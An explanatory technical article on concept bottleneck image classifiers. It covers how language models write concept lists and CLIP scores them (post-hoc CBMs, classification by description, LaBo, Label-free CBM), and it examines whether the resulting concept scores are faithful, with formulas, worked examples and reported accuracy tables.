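# Concept bottleneck models guided by language models: how they work and whether their concepts are faithful

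## What a concept bottleneck model is and what "faithful" can mean

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, it first scores the photograph on a fixed list of concepts, which are short phrases such as "red breast" or "webbed feet" that name something a person could look for. It then picks the species from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species through thousands of intermediate numbers that have no names. With a concept bottleneck, a person who doubts the answer can read the scores, see which ones contributed to it and overwrite any that look wrong.

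Researchers were using this design by 2009, in face and animal recognisers that predicted human-chosen attributes first, but neural networks that went directly from image to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed just over a hundred papers on such models, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. Part of that growth came from language models, which can write the list of concepts, and from models that relate pictures to text, which can score images for those concepts. Neither requires a person to check that a score called "red breast" is related to whether the bird has a red breast.

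### The two steps in symbols

The first component is a backbone, an image network that someone has already trained and whose weights usually stay frozen. It turns the image x into a vector of features z. The concept layer g turns those features into concept scores c, one for each named concept, and the label predictor f turns the scores into a class y. With φ for the backbone, the whole model is

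z = φ(x),  c = g(z),  y = f(c).

Notation varies between papers. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) describes the common case, in which g and f are both linear. Each concept score is then a weighted sum of the backbone features, and each class total is a weighted sum of the concept scores, plus a constant. A person can therefore read off how much each concept added to each class total.

Take a model with three concepts and two classes. A photograph scores 0.9 on red breast, 0.1 on webbed feet and 0.5 on long tail. The label predictor's weights for those concepts, in the same order, are 2, −1 and 0.5 for robin and −1, 3 and 0 for duck. The totals are

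robin: 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.95

duck: −1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.5 = −0.6

so the model answers "robin", and red breast accounts for 1.8 of the 1.95. Now suppose a birdwatcher can see that the feet are webbed and sets that score to 1. Robin drops to 1.05, duck rises to 2.1, and the answer flips.

Changing a score by hand like this is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues found that replacing predicted values with correct ones usually improved the final answer. But an intervention repairs only one prediction. Yan, Feng and colleagues point out in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) that it doesn't change the concept layer that produced the wrong value, so the model may make the same mistake on the next duck.

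### Training with human labels

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. The first used CUB, a public set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, in which crowdworkers with no special knowledge of birds had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes for each picture. The labels were noisy, because one person sometimes called a belly red where another called it rufous. The researchers therefore took a majority vote on each attribute within each species, applied the result to every bird of that species, and kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. The second task was to grade osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a four-step scale. Radiologists had rated each x-ray individually, and ten of their ratings, such as those for bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, served as concepts.

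The majority vote gives every robin in the training data the same 112 labels, whether or not its belly is in the picture, so a network that recognised a robin could reproduce them all without finding any of the features. This would work less well for the x-rays, because two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. The symbol c* denotes the human concept labels, and y* denotes the true class. L_C adds up how far each concept score is from its label, and L_Y measures the error in the predicted class.

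- *Independent* training fits the two parts separately. The concept layer minimises L_C(g(z), c*) and the label predictor minimises L_Y(f(c*), y*). The label predictor thus learns from human labels, and meets predicted scores only once the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training fits the concept layer in the same way, then fits the label predictor to its output by minimising L_Y(f(g(z)), y*).
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(z)), y*) + λ L_C(g(z), c*), where the number λ sets how much the concept labels count.

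Joint training becomes ordinary training that ignores the concepts as λ goes to zero, and approaches the sequential scheme as λ grows very large. In these experiments, training also adjusted the backbone, which later models mostly leave frozen. The "standard" model in the table has the same layers but is trained without the concept loss.

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Knee x-rays: error in grade (RMSE) | Birds: species wrong |
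|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | human concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | scores from a finished concept layer | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | scores from a concept layer still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | unnamed features | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between six and seven percentage points under independent and sequential training, but joint training recovered most of that drop because it also uses the class loss to train the concept layer. This raises some concern about faithfulness, since the class loss can shift the concept scores towards whatever helps to tell species apart.

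The concept scores disagreed with the bird labels only about 3% of the time under every scheme. This low error rate makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because about nine in ten labels are "no" and a model that always answered "no" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The bottleneck models still scored 0.92 out of 1 on F1, which gives no credit for correct "no" answers.

Later accounts state these results as a general rule. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes joint training as best for class accuracy, independent training as best for concept accuracy, and sequential training as combining the drawbacks of both. The claim about sequential training is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where it tied for the lowest error on the x-rays. Independent and sequential training also trained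 the concept layer identically in those experiments, so any difference in concept accuracy between them would be due to chance.

### The cost of labels, and CLIP

All three schemes need c*, a human answer for every pairing of a training image with a concept. For the birds, that meant about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, which then needed cleaning. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that concept labels are harder to get than class labels. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, said that lower accuracy and the need for hand-specified concepts had kept the models out of wide use. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, called the labelling "time consuming and labor intensive", and they had to do without it to build the first such model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in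 a thousand categories.

Koh and colleagues saw a case for collecting concept labels in medicine. A doctor who is already looking at an x-ray can add a few ratings with little extra work, and with those ratings the sequential knee model needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the standard model. But few datasets have an expert already examining the images.

CLIP offered a way to avoid labelling concepts by hand. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The networks are trained to match each image with its text, which makes the vectors of matching pairs point in more similar directions than those of mismatched pairs. The dot product of a phrase's vector and an image's vector then measures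 how well the two match. CLIP can therefore score every photograph in a dataset for "webbed feet" without anyone labelling the photographs by hand. Labels that come from such a model instead of a person are called surrogate labels.

The CLIP score measures how well a phrase fits a whole image. CLIP was trained to pair images with captions, and a caption about a duck matches a photograph of a duck well even when the duck's feet are under water. So a high score for "webbed feet" could come from the feet or from the general look of a duck pond.

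CLIP and similar networks also supply the usual yardstick for these models, the linear probe. This is a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone features z, with no concept layer in between. It uses the same features as the bottleneck model and has the same simple form at the end, so the difference in accuracy between the two is a fair estimate of what the concepts cost. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat that gap as a main reason why practitioners avoid the models. (Koh and colleagues used the term for something else: they trained linear probes to recover the concepts, not the classes, from an ordinary network. On the birds these got 9% of the concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models.)

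### Faithful to what?

The general definition of faithfulness comes from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. The paper insists on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation seems to people. An explanation of the robin that mentions a red breast is very plausible, even if the model relied on the lawn in the background.

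By that definition, a concept bottleneck model can look faithful by design. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) contrasts such models with other explanation methods, which have "no guarantee to faithfully represent the model's reasoning process". The contrast has some merit, because many methods explain a finished network from outside, and the network may have computed its answer differently. In a bottleneck model, the explanation consists of the same numbers that produced the answer.

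But this guarantee doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. If the concept scores are the only input to the label predictor, they drive the prediction whatever they contain. If we renamed "red breast" in the example above to "taken on a Tuesday", the robin would still win by 1.95 to −0.6, but the explanation would attribute 1.8 of the total to the day of the week.

The question of whether the concept layer drives the prediction arises only when the model has a side channel, a second path from the image to the prediction that does not pass through the concepts. Designers add one to regain accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which a single extra unit carries the class itself, so the label predictor can ignore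 every concept. They regard models without a side channel as fully interpretable in their representations, because the prediction depends only on the concepts. A footnote adds an important condition, that leakage and similar problems have been dealt with.

By construction, the image x cannot affect the model's answer y once the concept scores c are fixed. Knab and colleagues note that the design also implicitly assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image that bears on the true class. No architecture can ensure this. For example, three concepts will not separate 200 species of bird, and a model trained with so few will either make errors or pass more information through the scores than the concept names cover.

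So the questions worth testing are about what the scores contain, such as whether each score tracks the concept in its name. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) use "faithful" in this sense in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call a concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected error E[L(g(z), c*)] between its scores and the true concepts, averaged over images from the task at hand. This excludes a layer that learned "striped" from pictures of fabric and fails on the task's zebras. The definition requires only the best available layer, which may still be poor. If the backbone features contain no information about whether feet are webbed, the best g can do is give every bird the average score. Srivastava and colleagues also use "faithful" for a match between concepts and image, and list leakage as a separate problem.

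A concept score can be correct and still rest on the wrong evidence. Yan and colleagues show a model that correctly detects a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but the scores depend most on the lamp's stem and the background behind the cat. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, also count this as a failure of faithfulness. Their example is a "red fruit" score that depends on the presence of a fruit bowl. Such a score may be right on nearly all ordinary photographs, but it goes wrong when the bowl is empty.

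A concept score can carry information beyond its concept, a problem called leakage that researchers have reported in these models since 2021. Suppose the score for "red breast" is 0.90 for every robin and 0.95 for every bullfinch. Both scores are correct, since both birds have red breasts. With hard concepts, the label predictor receives only yes or no, so the two birds look the same. With soft concepts, it receives the decimals and can use them to tell the species apart. Someone reading the explanation sees "red breast" and can't tell that the number also identified the species. Moreau and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if the model detects its concepts properly and the scores encode nothing beyond the intended meaning. They distinguish two ways a score can fail the second condition, by containing extra information about the class or about other concepts.

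Finally, Tapli and colleagues want a model's accuracy to reflect "faithfully" how relevant its concepts are, so a model should do worse with irrelevant ones. To test this, one can replace the whole list with unrelated phrases, retrain the model and compare the accuracy. This goes further than the Tuesday example, where only a name changed and the numbers stayed the same, because the new phrases produce new scores. If accuracy doesn't fall, the choice of concepts contributed nothing to it. That can happen even though the scores determine every prediction, because enough scores of any kind can together preserve most of the information in the backbone features.

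A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The robin and bullfinch scores are perfectly accurate about the birds' breasts, but they leak. Schmalwasser and colleagues stress the reverse case, in which the errors they study in concept layers would remain even without leakage. Class accuracy doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because a model that recovers the backbone features from meaningless scores can classify as well as one that detects real breasts and feet.

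*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues for graded measures of how far, and how often, an interpretation is faithful in practice. If faithfulness were all-or-nothing, a single counterexample would disprove it, and almost every method has one. A bottleneck model therefore needs a separate measurement for each of these properties, and often for each concept, since the same model may detect red breasts well and webbed feet hardly at all.

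## Concepts written by GPT-3 and scored by CLIP

Three designs from 2022 removed the need for human concept labels in stages. All three can use CLIP to score images against concepts. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models took their concepts from existing collections. Classification by description used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write the concepts. LaBo (Language Guided Bottlenecks) selected concepts from GPT-3's phrases and trained a label predictor on the scores.

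### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, started with a network that someone had already trained and fitted a concept layer to its features. Each concept is a direction in the space of those features. To find the direction for "stripes", they took 50 pairs of images, one of each pair with stripes and one without, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, known as a concept activation vector, points from the plain images towards the striped ones. If v is that vector, an image with features z gets the score

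c = (z · v) / ‖v‖²

The example images can come from a different dataset. For a skin lesion classifier, the researchers took eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a separate collection of annotated images. On the CUB bird dataset, a model trained with Koh and colleagues' method needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy.

When the backbone is CLIP, the example images are unnecessary too, because CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as v. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They collected every entry linked to a class by one of five relations: has a, is a, part of, has property and made of. For "cat", this gives whiskers and sharp claws. The "is a" relation gives broader categories, such as "canine" for "dog", so some concepts are closer to class names than to visible features.

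The label predictor is linear, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. When its accuracy falls too far below that of the original network, a hybrid version adds a residual predictor r, a second linear function that works directly on the backbone features. The class totals become f(c) + r(z). The researchers fit r last, with the concept layer and label predictor frozen. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

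| Model, all on the same CLIP backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Concepts from example images | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| ConceptNet concepts, CLIP text vectors | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| ConceptNet concepts plus side channel | 87.4% | 69.1% |

The side channel recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. This is expected, because the concept scores are linear in z, so f(c) + r(z) is also linear in z, and r could reproduce the linear probe whatever the concepts were. Fitting r last leaves the concept weights unchanged, and a user can drop r to see how well the concepts do alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that r changed the prediction only where the concepts had given a wrong answer. But the hybrid leads by nine percentage points on CIFAR-100, so at least nine in every hundred images are classified correctly only because of the side channel, and a list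 of concepts can't explain those answers. Yang and colleagues objected that the hybrid in effect averages a bottleneck model with a black box. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise describes the side channel as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

In one medical test, the version without a side channel used eight concepts to separate benign from malignant lesions with an AUROC of 0.947, close to the original network's 0.963. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.) On a second set of lesions the figures were 0.736 and 0.821, although the paper says the model matched the original there too. For both sets, the concepts were learned from example images rather than taken from CLIP's text vectors, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered less reliable for specialist terms like "blue-whitish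 veil".

### Classification by description

ConceptNet covers common objects, and Yang and colleagues argued that its coverage was too thin for ImageNet or for fine distinctions between species. A language model can describe almost any class that people have written about. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 for useful features for distinguishing each class in a photo, and used the resulting list D(y) as that class's concepts. The score for class y on image x is the average

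s(y, x) = (1 / |D(y)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over the descriptions d in D(y),

where φ is CLIP's measure of how well d matches the image. The class with the highest average wins. There is no training, and every description of a class counts equally.

This method was more accurate than the usual way of classifying with CLIP, which compares the image with the class names alone. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.0% with a small version of CLIP and from 71.6% to 75.0% with a larger one, ViT-L/14. With the larger version, the gain was seven points on satellite images but only 0.4 points on the CUB bird images.

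The texts given to CLIP still included the class name, as in "hen, which has a beak", because a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. A high score for such a text may come from the word "hen". Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024), in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, later ran the method with and without the names on five families of plants, fish and fungi, each containing five or six species. Averaged over the families, accuracy was 29.6% with names and descriptions together, 27.9% with names alone and 21.7% with descriptions alone. Random guessing would score between 17% and 20%. People seldom describe these species online, so the result may understate what descriptions contribute for more common things.

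Menon and Vondrick tested whether descriptions help when CLIP has not learned the name. They added five photographs each of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and of the online game Wordle to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. CLIP was trained before the blockage and before Wordle's release. For each subject, all five photographs ranked among the ten best matches for GPT-3's descriptions. Searching by name found none of the Wordle pictures and only one of the ship, which had its name painted on the side. This is fairly good evidence that CLIP responds to the content of descriptions, at least when picking out a conspicuous object from unrelated ones.

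Some of GPT-3's lists were wrong in ways that recurred in later work. For jackfruit, it listed taste and smell. For Vespa, a make of scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, because "vespa" is Italian for wasp. CLIP also made errors. Its ten best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two chow chows, a breed of dog.

### How LaBo writes and chooses its concepts

Yang and colleagues wanted concepts that do not name the class and a label predictor whose weights could be trained. They first gave GPT-3 five prompts, which asked what a class looks like and for descriptions of its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. They collected 500 sentences per class, which cost about 20 cents per class, or about $200 for ImageNet's thousand classes. For specialised datasets they added a general word to the class name, since "bishop of llandaff" otherwise yields sentences about bishops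 instead of a flower. Some ambiguities remained, such as ImageNet's "mouse", which is the animal, though GPT-3 wrote about the computer accessory.

A smaller language model, T5, then split the sentences into phrases. The researchers trained it on 500 sentences they had split by hand. For example, it was meant to extract "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest".

Next, a script removed class names by matching strings. It turned "leaves of the orange dahlia" into "leaves of the flower" and deleted phrases that contained every word of a name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot". String matching misses synonyms. One of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the water lily is "member of the nymphaeaceae family", which uses the Latin name for the water lily family.

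This leaves a large set of candidate phrases S_y for each class y. LaBo keeps a subset C_y, by default 50 phrases per class, though the final bird model had ten per species. It looks for the subset with the highest value of

F(C_y) = α Σ_{c ∈ C_y} D(c) + β Σ_{s ∈ S_y} max_{c ∈ C_y} cos(s, c)

The first term rewards phrases that discriminate between classes. The second rewards coverage. It takes the cosine similarity between the CLIP text vectors of each candidate s and the phrase most similar to it on the chosen list, then sums these similarities over all candidates. A list of 50 phrases that all mean "brown" would score poorly on coverage because it would be a bad match for the other candidates. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

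The discriminability D(c) takes three steps to compute. Sim(y, c) is the average CLIP dot product between the phrase c and the training images of class y. Dividing by the total over all classes gives shares that add up to one:

p(y | c) = Sim(y, c) / Σ_{y′} Sim(y′, c)

Then D(c) is the negative entropy of those shares:

D(c) = Σ_y p(y | c) log p(y | c)

Take three classes, robin, duck and heron, and a phrase with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms,

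D = 0.9 × (−0.105) + 2 × 0.05 × (−2.996) ≈ −0.39

A phrase that matches all three classes equally has shares of one third each, so D = log(1/3) ≈ −1.10. The phrase that separates the classes has a higher value, −0.39.

The value would be the same if the duck had the 0.9 share and the phrase came from the robin's list. The formula contains nothing specific to class y, although Yang and colleagues say that the score favours concepts aligned with images of y and few other classes. A wrong phrase can therefore score well if CLIP strongly associates it with a different class. That may explain why "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which sounds like a description of a pickup truck, was among the top three concepts for "horse" in the CIFAR-10 model.

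Real CLIP similarities also tend to differ much less than in this example. If the three averages were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, D would be −1.0979, compared with −1.0986 if all three were equal. Such small differences would explain why the researchers set α to ten million for most datasets, while β never exceeded 100. On ImageNet they set β to zero, so the coverage term did not affect the choice of phrases for that model.

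Trying every possible list is out of the question, since there are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 phrases from 500. LaBo uses greedy search: it starts from an empty list, adds whichever phrase raises F the most, and repeats until the list is full. This works well because F has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. If A is part of a longer list B, then any further phrase v satisfies

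F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

"Pale breast" adds a lot of coverage to an empty list but little to one that already contains "white chest". A phrase's discriminability is the same no matter when it is added. If a submodular function never decreases as the list grows, greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and it often does better in practice.

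As written, F can fall when a phrase is added, although Yang and colleagues state that it never does. D(c) is at most zero, so each new phrase lowers the first term. Adding log N to every D(c), where N is the number of classes, fixes this by making them all non-negative. It raises the value of every 50-phrase list by the same amount, so greedy search makes the same choices and the guarantee holds for the shifted function. When β is zero, the search takes the 50 phrases with the highest D(c), which is the exact optimum.

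### From concept scores to a class

In LaBo, only the label predictor is trained. The concept layer scores an image for a phrase by taking the dot product of their CLIP vectors. The label predictor has one weight for each pair of class and concept, and it normalises these weights with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one.

The LaBo paper is inconsistent about the axis of its softmax. The text says that it runs along the concepts axis, so that each class's weights sum to one across the concepts, but the formula sums over classes, so that each concept's weights sum to one across the classes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, built on LaBo and repeated both the text and the formula, so neither paper settles the question. In the released code, YueYANG1996's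 *LaBo* on GitHub, the model is in asso_opt.py, where anyone reproducing the weights can check the axis.

On either reading, every weight is greater than zero, so a concept can't count against a class the way webbed feet did against the robin in the earlier example. Each class total in the ImageNet model also draws on all 50,000 concepts, however small most of their weights are, so a display of the top three omits nearly all of them. Removing the softmax lowered average accuracy over 11 datasets from 63.0% to 52.7% with one training image per class, and from 85.7% to 81.3% with all the data.

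According to Kim and colleagues, LaBo's weights before the softmax start at 1 if GPT-3 wrote the concept for that class and 0 otherwise. After the softmax, a class's own concepts weigh e ≈ 2.72 times as much as the others. Every class gives the same small weight to other classes' concepts, so their contribution cancels when the model compares classes, and the model picks the class whose own concepts have the highest total score. If each phrase belongs to only one class, an untrained LaBo is therefore the same classifier as Menon and Vondrick's, without the class names. Training then adjusts the weights to fit the labelled images.

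### How accurate LaBo was

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, the CUB bird dataset, and sets of skin lesions, textures, satellite images and human actions. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 63.35% | 68.10% | 72.08% | 76.19% | 79.11% | 85.72% |
| Linear probe | 51.69% | 65.13% | 72.33% | 77.38% | 81.53% | 87.38% |

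LaBo leads the linear probe by nearly 12 points with one image per class, but this lead disappears by four images per class. With all the data, the linear probe is ahead by 1.7 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe uses CLIP's image features from just before they are projected into the space shared with text, while LaBo uses them from just after.

The gap between LaBo and the probe varied widely by dataset. With one image per class, LaBo scored 80% on food, compared with the probe's 58%, but on flowers it scored 82% and the probe 88%. Much of what GPT-3 wrote about flowers, such as their scientific names, was not visual. With all the data, LaBo trailed the probe by 4.4 points on textures and 2.6 on birds, and the two were level on ImageNet.

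The one-image result shows how useful prior knowledge about the classes is. A linear probe has to learn what a robin is from a single photograph, whereas LaBo also has GPT-3's description. CLIP given only the class names is a more demanding comparison. In Menon and Vondrick's tests, the same ViT-L/14 version of CLIP reached 71.6% on ImageNet this way, without any training images. LaBo reached 51.1% with one image per class and exceeded 71.6% only at 16 images, with 72.6%. Removing the names makes the explanations more informative, but it also discards much of the information CLIP has about the classes.

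On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues report 69.1% accuracy for LaBo and 56.0% for a post-hoc model without a side channel. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own figure for the post-hoc model is 60.0%, still well below LaBo's. But LaBo had 5,000 concepts for this dataset, 50 per class, while the post-hoc model had 527 from ConceptNet, so the comparison can't show whether LaBo did better because its concepts were better or because it had more of them.

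### How much the choice of concepts mattered

To test the selection step, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a random draw from each class's candidates. Average accuracy fell from 63.03% to 59.24% with one image per class, but only from 85.71% to 85.06% with all the data. These runs differ slightly from those in the main table. Choosing the phrases that best matched the class's images did worse than the random draw in both cases.

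When there are plenty of labelled images, it hardly matters which of GPT-3's concepts the model keeps for each class, and the number it keeps matters more. When the model was trained on all the data, going from one concept per class to 50 raised accuracy from 78.95% to 85.71%, ten times the gain from selecting concepts carefully.

The random draw shows that class accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a concept list. It is also a poor guide to how the concepts look to people, since human raters found the randomly drawn phrases easier to match to images, on average, than the ones LaBo selected. The result does not show that the meaning of the concepts is irrelevant, because the random phrases still came from GPT-3's descriptions of the right class, and the initial weights still tied them to it. Other researchers later ran the stricter test, with unrelated phrases.

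In a second set of experiments, the researchers repeated the ImageNet test with concepts from smaller versions of GPT-3, from Wikipedia sentences and from definitions in WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

| Source of the ImageNet concepts | One image per class | All images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 51.09% | 83.97% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 43.12% | 83.96% |
| Wikipedia | 48.76% | 84.07% |
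| WordNet | 49.37% | 83.93% |
| No concepts (linear probe) | 42.25% | 83.90% |

With one image per class, the largest language model is clearly best. With all the images, every accuracy in the column is within 0.2 points of the others, including that of the linear probe, which uses no concepts. The simpler explanation is that 50,000 scores preserve nearly everything in the CLIP features that helps with classification, whoever wrote the phrases. This also suggests that replacing GPT-3, now several generations old, with a current language model would do little for accuracy on large datasets. Alternatively, all four sources may happen to describe the thousand classes equally well.

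Yang and colleagues also attribute how well the human-written text did to the Wikipedia and WordNet concepts lying closer to the class names in CLIP's text space than GPT-3's concepts do. The human-written concepts may work partly as paraphrases of the names, which helps accuracy but makes them less useful as explanations.

### Better prompts and better searches

Later work tried to repair the concept lists. Kim and colleagues went after phrases that nobody could see in a picture, such as "most common type of precancerous lesion in the united states". They reasoned that CLIP's score for such a phrase should barely change from one image to the next. They therefore measured the standard deviation of each phrase's scores over a set of unlabelled images, and added it to LaBo's objective as a third term:

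V(c) = standard deviation of the CLIP score of c over the images

On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images with seven diagnoses, accuracy with one image per class rose from 36.5% to 53.2%. The other gains were between 0.2 and 3.1 points, and the smallest came with all the data. The one-image figure may be unreliable because results vary widely with so few training images. For example, the linear probe scored 58.5% with two images per class but 44.9% with four.

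The phrases with the lowest V(c) did indeed describe things an image can't show, like "may not become apparent for years". The five with the highest included "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders" and "nose, ears, lips, and hands". The second phrase names visible body parts, but it describes where lesions occur, not what they look like. A varying score shows that CLIP responds to something in the images, but not necessarily to what the phrase describes.

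Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, organised the concepts differently. In LaBo, the label predictor can give weight to any concept for any class, so it can learn to recognise tigers by a concept about jungle. Zhang and colleagues instead used the same attributes, such as colour, shape and texture, for every class, and gave each class one concept per attribute. For example, the colour concept for the sooty albatross is "dark grey". The label predictor scores each class using only that class's concepts.

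They found that a language model performs poorly when asked directly for a complete list of attributes, so they split the task into three prompts. The language model first describes each class freely, then summarises which attributes those descriptions mention, and finally fills in the entries that are missing for some classes. This produced 37 attributes for the CUB birds and 55 for ImageNet, compared with 7 and 17 in an earlier list. Because a new class needs only its own row of entries, the classifier can also handle classes it has not trained on, using weights from known classes with similar names.

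This structure stops the label predictor from using the jungle concept for tigers, unless the language model listed jungle among the tiger's features. But it doesn't control how CLIP scores each concept, so the score for "orange with black stripes" can still rise because of the jungle behind the animal.

Zhang and colleagues also trained CLIP's image network to produce a separate feature vector for each attribute, hoping to make the scores more precise. The target for each training image was the entry for its true class, so every image of a sooty albatross counted as an example of "dark grey", whatever the lighting or angle. The majority-vote labels for CUB had the same weakness.

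Both of these methods need the name of the class, but the method of Chiquier and colleagues does not. It starts with random words as the attributes of each class and scores images as Menon and Vondrick did, by averaging CLIP's scores over the list. It then gives a language model, Llama 2, several earlier lists for a class, ranked by performance, and asks for a new one. The new list joins the pool if it lowers the classification error, and the cycle repeats. This is an evolutionary search in which the language model supplies the mutations. A preliminary round evolves lists that separate each class from unrelated things, so that the main search begins with sensible attributes.

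On the five families of species, the evolved lists averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 30% for classification by description with the class names included. Each family's accuracies are multiples of 1/50 or 1/60, which suggests test sets of only 50 or 60 photographs, but the evolved lists scored highest in all five families. The researchers also tested two sets of images that a generative model had drawn from nonsense words, for which no written descriptions exist. The evolved lists reached 79% and 59% on these sets, while class names alone gave 39% on both.

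These gains come from selecting attributes by their effect on class accuracy. The search does not check whether a lichen has the attributes on its list. It keeps any phrase whose CLIP score separates the species, even if the phrase is false. Joint training raised doubts about Koh and colleagues' concept scores for the same reason, although here the scores stay fixed and the search changes the names.

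All of this work used CLIP to score concepts, and apart from Zhang and colleagues' attribute vectors, it used CLIP unchanged. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit CLIP's matching of images and text for the strong results of recent models, but say this general matching is poorly suited to the fine detail that many concepts describe. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) still takes its concept scores from a frozen CLIP, computed once before training, but replaces the linear label predictor with layers that can also represent interactions between pairs of concepts.

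## Concept layers trained on labels made by other models

LaBo and post-hoc models whose concepts come from text take their concept scores directly from CLIP. The backbone therefore has to be CLIP, even for someone who already has a good classifier for birds or x-rays. Label-free CBM (2023) and VLG-CBM (2024) instead use a vision-language model to label the training images once. A new concept layer then learns to predict those labels from the features of any backbone, and the vision-language model isn't needed after training.

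The choice of backbone can greatly affect accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues built the same kind of bird classifier on two different networks. It identified 60.4% of the CUB birds correctly on CLIP's image network, and 75.8% on a smaller network that had already learned to classify the same 200 species. But the smaller network's features already separate the species, which makes it easier for a concept layer to predict "red breast" by recognising a robin instead of detecting the red breast itself.

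### How Label-free CBM writes and filters its concepts

To build Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for three things about each class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt included two worked examples that stayed the same for every dataset. They ran each prompt twice because GPT-3's answers vary. For "goldfish", the first prompt produced phrases like "a long, flowing tail".

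The researchers designed the second prompt to elicit surroundings, and the CIFAR-10 list included a food bowl, a gas station and the sea. An explanation that names the road under a car can still be faithful if the score responds to roads. The researchers used only the first prompt for the birds.

Five filters then shorten the list. The table follows one run on CIFAR-10, which started with 177 concepts.

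| Reason for removal | Rule | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close to a class name | text similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Too close to another concept | text similarity above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Apparently absent from the images | mean of the five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
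| Poorly learned by the concept layer | similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The text similarities are calculated using both CLIP's text network and a separate model for comparing sentences. The cutoff for absence depends on the dataset and rises to 0.28 for ImageNet, while the other four cutoffs stay fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of the values by trial and error, looking for models with useful explanations.

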